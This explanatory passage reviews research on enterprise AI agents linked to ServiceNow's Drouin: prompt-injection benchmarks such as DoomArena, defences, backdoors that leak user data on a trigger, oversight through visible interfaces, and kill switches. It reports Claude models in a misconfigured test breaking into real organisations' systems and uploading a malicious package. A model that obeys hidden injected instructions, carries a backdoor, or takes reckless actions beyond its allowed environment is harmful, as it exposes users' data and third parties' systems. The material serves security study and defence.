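However, task success under attack also fell to 0%. As soon as a guardrail detects an attack, DoomArena ends the task and counts it as failed. Ending the task may be the right response to a rare attack, but it lets anyone who can place an advertisement stop the agent from working. A guardrail that removed the hostile text and let the agent continue could avoid this.

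The judge was weaker on τ-bench. It lowered the success rate of hostile customers' attacks on GPT-4o only from 29.3% to 22.7%. It also reduced GPT-4o's success on ordinary airline tasks from 47.3% to 33.3%. A dishonest customer is probably harder to recognise than a planted instruction, because honest customers ask for refunds and upgrades too.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, and judged it largely ineffective. It detected none of the τ-bench attacks and usually made little difference on WebArena. But they had set it to flag only one of its 14 categories, code interpreter abuse, and none of these attacks was mainly of that kind. The result shows that this setting offers poor protection, but it is much weaker evidence about the classifier as a whole.

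### Later assessments and reuse

The most specific criticism of DoomArena is in *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on protecting browser agents. It points out that DoomArena's browser tests contain no tasks with confidential data, and that they count an attack as successful if the agent reaches the attacker's site, even if it gives nothing away. The browser tests also omit attacks that stay within one website, such as getting an agent to copy a user's private email address into a public profile. The criticism doesn't apply to the hostile catalogue in τ-bench, where the attacker's goal is personal data.

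The definition of success matters because an agent can start to follow an attacker's instructions and then fail to complete the attack. WASP, another test of web agents, found partial attack success in up to 86% of cases. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), WASP's creators described the protection against complete attacks as largely "security by incompetence". That protection would disappear as agents improve. DoomArena's 97.4% for pop-ups is a good measure of how often an attacker can divert an agent, but not of how often a user loses something.

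Other researchers have used DoomArena to test new defences. In *CausalArmor*, Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) ran the hostile-catalogue test on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an attacker that could read the conversation and adapt to it. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham co-wrote both papers, so this assessment is not fully independent. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 88.9% of tasks, more than twice the rate for the 2024 models, though differences in the set-up may account for part of the gap. Gemini also completed 73.6% of ordinary tasks, so its greater ability did not make it more resistant to attack.

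CausalArmor checks what is driving the agent before it takes a consequential step, such as sending a message. For each part X of the input, it calculates

Δ(X) = log P(action | whole input) − log P(action | input without X)

A large Δ means the agent would have been much less likely to choose the action without that part. For a legitimate action, the user's request should matter most. If a piece of outside text matters more, CausalArmor has a language model clean that text, blanks out the agent's reasoning from after it read the text, and lets the agent choose again. A smaller model calculates Δ to save time.

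This reduced attack success to 3.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. The agent took 38% longer. PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, reduced attack success to 5.6% but also lowered ordinary task success to 55.1%. Kim and colleagues warned that an attacker might evade CausalArmor by spreading an instruction over several pieces of text.

Other defences also tend to block useful work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested ten of them on tasks in which the agent has to follow some instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o as the agent, PiGuard cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7% but also cut ordinary task success from 53.3% to 10.0%. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program in advance, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. PromptGuard2 preserved task success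 but let 27% of attacks through. The best compromise was a model that Meta's researchers had trained to resist injections, with 55.0% task success and 9.0% attack success. As with DoomArena's judge, a defence's attack success rate means little without its task success rate.

SPIDES instead protects agents without relying on the model to recognise an attack. Website operators label which parts of a page are trustworthy and which are confidential. SPIDES hides untrusted and confidential text from the agent, and asks the user before any action that could misuse that text. It blocked all 56 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark, even when they assumed that the attacker could dictate the model's output. Agents completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The main obstacle is that operators would have to add the labels and keep them correct.

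### How well newer models resist

DoomArena's original results are for models from 2024. A year later, pop-up attacks still worked almost every time. *SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested each model on 30 pop-up tasks, using agents that also saw screenshots. The attacker fully achieved its goal in 96.7% of tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 93.3% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Instructions planted in a page's text succeeded less often, between 23% and 47% of the time for these three models.

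Attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Attackers can usually try more than once, so the single-attempt rate understates the danger.

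*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which human attackers carried out over 8,000 successful attacks on 13 models. This count shows that weaknesses were widespread, but it is not a success rate. The paper also examines whether attacks could be hidden from the user.

Anthropic's models became markedly more resistant to prompt injection later in 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that this was the model's largest gain in its tests of agent safety. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to a review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), those models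 also showed better resistance.

This is a large drop from DoomArena's 88.5% for pop-up attacks on Claude, but the tests differ, since Anthropic ran its own 129 scenarios in its own software. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. Li and colleagues add that newer models have probably seen the best-known attack templates in training, so a low score on an old test may not carry over to new attacks.

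The same model did worse in SPIDES. In six of its scenarios, the attacker planted false information that the task depended on, instead of an instruction. Zverev and colleagues let the models respond freely in these scenarios. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 40% of runs with Claude Opus 5, 53% with the newer Opus 5.5 and 80% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six scenarios are too few to rank the models, but training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't teach it which facts to believe. DoomArena's browser tests do not cover this kind of attack.

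### Backdoors

All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the model itself. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if someone has. Drouin and Dvijotham jointly led the project, published in 2026, which studies backdoors, harmful behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. An attacker could introduce one through training examples from an outside supplier, a ready-made model that a company downloads and adapts, or websites and tools that another agent visits while collecting training examples. When the trigger was present, the resulting agents leaked confidential user data in over 80% of cases. They otherwise did their tasks about as well as cleanly trained agents, so a normal benchmark would not have exposed them. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and four guardrail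 models that screened the training data let through enough harmful examples for the attack to work. A detector that analyses changes in a model's weights caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks, which makes it useless in practice. Most of the experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters. In a check on customer-service tasks, the attack succeeded about 99.7% of the time on models with 14 and 32 billion, so a moderate increase in size gave no protection. The study did not test the much larger models that leading companies sell.

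## Drouin's views on the reliability and safety of enterprise agents

Drouin's statements in his own name are brief. On his homepage, he lists four things that limit companies' use of AI: trustworthiness, security, the execution of long tasks and the difficulty of measuring progress reliably. For his ICML 2025 talk on computer-use agents, he announced a review of recent progress and of the problems that still limit the agents' impact in companies. He argues more fully in papers with colleagues and in the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS 2025.

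All of these concern agents used at work. His homepage, his staff profile and the abstracts of the two talks do not mention catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or humanity, so his opinion on it is unknown.

### Oversight through the visible interface

An agent can operate software by clicking and typing like an employee, or by sending commands through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program control another without a screen. In WorkArena, Drouin and colleagues argued that agents using the visible interface are more transparent and easier for people to oversee. They wrote that assistants using APIs are often hard for users to inspect, and that not all software has a suitable API.

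Their main reason was that the user can hand over control and take it back at any point. They compared this with the six levels of automation in driving. An agent might only find the right menu, or fill in a form and leave the rest to the employee, or place a whole order. If it types 60 laptops instead of six, an employee who is watching can correct the number before the order goes through. An agent using an API may place the order before the employee sees anything.

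Developers can narrow this difference by having an API agent ask for confirmation before it places an order and keep a log. According to ServiceNow's description in Fortune (2026), its "AI specialists" complete whole business processes without human intervention and leave a full audit trail. With a shared screen, however, a person can step in during the task instead of investigating from a log afterwards.

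Hidden text is a more serious problem for the argument. The web agents in DoomArena read the accessibility tree, which includes labels that never appear on the screen. Bansal, Boisvert and colleagues, including Drouin, explain in the ServiceNow article *AI agents, meet your doom* that the attackers put their instructions in these labels on banners and pop-ups. An employee watching the browser would have seen an ordinary advertisement and then the agent going to an unfamiliar address.

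The visible interface therefore shows what an agent does, but not everything it reads, so an employee can take over only after the agent has begun to obey the attacker. That is too late in DoomArena's browser tests, which count an attack as successful once the agent reaches the attacker's address. If the attack requires more steps, such as entering a password, an alert employee could still prevent the damage. An agent that works only from screenshots would avoid hidden labels, but visible text could still mislead it.

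The argument also depends on somebody watching the agent. Burleigh (2026), in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*, reported that Paul Fipps, ServiceNow's president of global customer operations, said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. Being able to take back control is of little use to such clients.

Some developers have also given up the visible interface for practical reasons. In *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, King and Mendis (2026) describe an agent for IT staff that their company first built in early 2025 to work through a browser. They later connected it directly to APIs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking language models to other software, to make it finish tasks faster. Drouin and colleagues' case is much stronger for an employee working alongside one agent than for a company that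 runs many agents unattended.

### Whether safety can be separated from performance

Drouin makes his broadest claim about safety in the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Agentic Full-Stack Benchmarking for Knowledge Work*, where he argues that safety and security "cannot be meaningfully separated from primary task performance". The conference's page for the talk names no speaker, but Drouin's homepage lists a talk called "Full Stack Benchmarking for Knowledge Work" with the same opening sentence.

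The abstract does not explain why, but DoomArena suggests two reasons. First, harm can undo the value of a completed task. If an agent exchanges a customer's shoes but also sends the customer's address to an attacker, the benchmark's check records a success, though no shop would be satisfied with the result. Second, defences affect performance. DoomArena's GPT-4o judge stopped every attack in the browser tests, but it also stopped the user's task.

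By this standard, the success rates in WorkArena++ are incomplete. In that paper, Boisvert, Drouin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the agents' safety or their resistance to malicious behaviour, and called this an important barrier to real-world use.

It doesn't follow that evaluators should merge everything into one score. The natural candidate for a merged score is the share of tasks that an agent completes without causing harm:

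P(success without harm) = P(success) − P(success with harm)

Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks and harms nobody, while agent B completes all 100 but leaks private data in 40 of them. A score that counts only tasks completed without harm gives both 60%, yet a bank would much rather have A, whose failures only waste time. An attack success rate alone is also inadequate, since an agent that refuses to do anything would score a perfect 0%. DoomArena avoids both problems by reporting task success and attack success separately. Drouin's claim holds up best as a rule for interpreting results, with both rates measured on the same runs and neither used alone to judge an agent.

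Incidents at Anthropic provide a test of Drouin's views from outside ServiceNow. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on September 9, along with an assessment of the models' behaviour.

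According to Anthropic's assessment, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

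The incidents support Drouin's claim. No attacker had planted an instruction, and the harm came from the models' work on the task. The tests required breaking into computers, so a score that counted only successful break-ins could have rewarded the actions that harmed outsiders. Recognising that a target is real is part of doing this kind of work both competently and safely.

The incidents also show why safety needs to be measured separately. Anthropic found the cases by searching records of its tests, but its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic has also given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's independent investigation was initially planned to last eight weeks.

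The incidents do not show how often a released Claude model would cause such harm in an office, because they involved a misconfiguration and missing safeguards.

### Long tasks and METR's doubling estimate

In the same abstract, Drouin takes up a well-known estimate of how fast agents are improving. METR reported in early 2025 that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. If L₀ is the length at the start, the length after t months is

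L(t) = L₀ · 2^(t/7)

At this rate, a limit of one hour would become two hours after seven months and eight hours after 21.

Drouin does not dispute that progress has been rapid, but he argues that in long, open-ended office work, agents have made real advances while even the best still face problems they have yet to overcome. His evidence comes from benchmarks by ServiceNow and others that cover browser use, understanding images and other media, data analysis, and deep research (gathering information from many sources and writing a report on it).

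*DRBench* (Abaskohi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceNow's benchmark for deep research. Drouin was one of 12 authors on the paper, which was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks gives the agent a role in a company. The agent has to combine information from the public web with information from private files such as spreadsheets, PDFs, internal wikis, emails and presentations. For example, someone planning a product might need to know whether a new regulation affects it. The regulation would be online, the sales figures in a spreadsheet, and a promise to an important customer in an old email.

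No single database entry could show that such a report is right, so a WorkArena-style validator would not be enough. *DRBench* instead scores a report on three qualities:

- **Insight recall** concerns how many of the relevant findings the report contains. If a task has ten and the report includes six, recall is 60%.
- **Distractor avoidance** concerns whether the agent leaves out irrelevant material. Without it, an agent could raise its recall by copying in everything it found.
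- **Report quality** concerns the report as a piece of writing. A well-written report can still miss the most important email.

This supports Drouin's point that task length leaves out a lot. METR's method requires classifying each run as a success or a failure, and a report with six of ten findings does not clearly count as either. Two reports that would take a person equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty if one requires a single document and the other requires facts from five.

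But DRBench can't show that the doubling estimate is wrong. Testing the estimate would require human completion times for DRBench's tasks and results from models released over several years. Agents could be improving at METR's rate on research reports while still producing poor ones.

WorkArena++ is better evidence of uneven progress because researchers have run it on successive models. The best L2 score rose about tenfold within 2024, then hardly moved in the 2026 papers. Even this comparison is rough, since a success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure the length of task a model can handle.

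The seven-month figure describes the trend in models up to early 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the figure does not measure the pace in late 2026.

### Jobs, privacy and human skills

The two WorkArena papers differ on how agents will affect employment. In the first, Drouin and colleagues expected disruption, but thought jobs were more likely to change than to disappear. Their example was the translation industry, which continued to thrive after automatic translation transformed it. They cited a 2021 article, which predates today's language models. They also suggested that benchmarks like theirs could help predict which jobs automation would affect, so that workers could retrain in time.

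In the second paper, from later in 2024, Boisvert, Drouin and colleagues wrote only that advanced agents "may lead to job displacement", without repeating the earlier forecast. Both papers also describe expected benefits, including higher productivity and new job opportunities for people with disabilities.

Kobie (2026) reported in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, said AI agents had saved the company from hiring 6,000 people in 2026. Acquisitions had brought in another 3,500 employees, so "business as usual" would have added 9,500. Instead, headcount stayed flat while revenue grew at the previous year's rate. McDermott said the company had laid nobody off because of AI.

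The figure of 6,000 is doubtful. It equals about a fifth of ServiceNow's 29,187 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Kobie pointed out that the company had grown by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025, and that McDermott did not explain why it would have needed so many more this time. McDermott's claim also advertises a product his company sells.

If the total did stay flat after acquisitions brought in 3,500 people, about as many other positions must have gone, through departures or cuts. The forecast in the first WorkArena paper contrasted jobs that change with jobs that are replaced. McDermott's account adds another possibility, jobs that a company never creates. Existing employees may well find that their work has changed, as Drouin and colleagues expected, while applicants find fewer openings.

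Reports from customers point to a shift in IT support, the occupation WorkArena used as its main example. According to Fortune, the software company Docusign aims to have AI resolve 90% of its IT tickets without human help, and Honeywell says its assistant has eliminated most service-desk conversations. Neither Docusign's target nor Honeywell's claim shows how many people lost or changed jobs. One company's hiring and two customers' support desks are too little evidence to judge the forecast for office work as a whole.

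The papers also mention other risks. Drouin and colleagues warned that agents that imitate people could carry out more elaborate cyberattacks, and proposed using language models with built-in restrictions as one protection. They also warned about privacy, because a workplace agent has to send sensitive information to a language model. DoomArena later showed, using a hostile catalogue, that an attacker can get an agent to reveal such information. Both papers mention the energy that agents consume.

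In WorkArena++, Boisvert, Drouin and colleagues added that relying on agents could erode people's skills and their ability to make decisions. This would weaken the first paper's case for human oversight. For example, an employee who no longer processes expenses may not notice when an agent deletes the wrong one.

### ServiceNow's kill switch

ServiceNow sells agents and software for controlling them, so it profits both when customers trust agents and when they worry about them. Drouin's research on the barriers to adoption serves this business, which is a reason to examine the choice of tests closely but does not make the results wrong. DoomArena, for instance, tested agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not ServiceNow's commercial agents.

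The company's executives, not Drouin, have made a "kill switch" part of their case to customers. McDermott said in July 2026 that ServiceNow already had a switch to stop agents that "go rogue", according to Moore (2026), in *We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue*. Amit Zavery, the company's president, described it as a way to cut off an agent's access as soon as something looks wrong. In the same article, he argued that companies should extend their usual identity and access rules to agents.

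Bhakti Pitre, ServiceNow's vice president for AI platform security products, prefers a graduated response when an agent goes wrong. Anthony (2026) reported in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that she told theCUBE, a livestreaming studio, "It's not on and off." If an agent stops producing results, a pause and an investigation may be enough. If an agent that may offer discounts of 10% starts giving 100% after a prompt injection, the company should shut it down. Pitre also wants companies to know which business processes depend on an agent before they stop it.

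Her approach addresses the weakness of DoomArena's all-or-nothing judge. But even a graduated response begins only when a person or system notices a problem, and hidden instructions are designed to go unnoticed.
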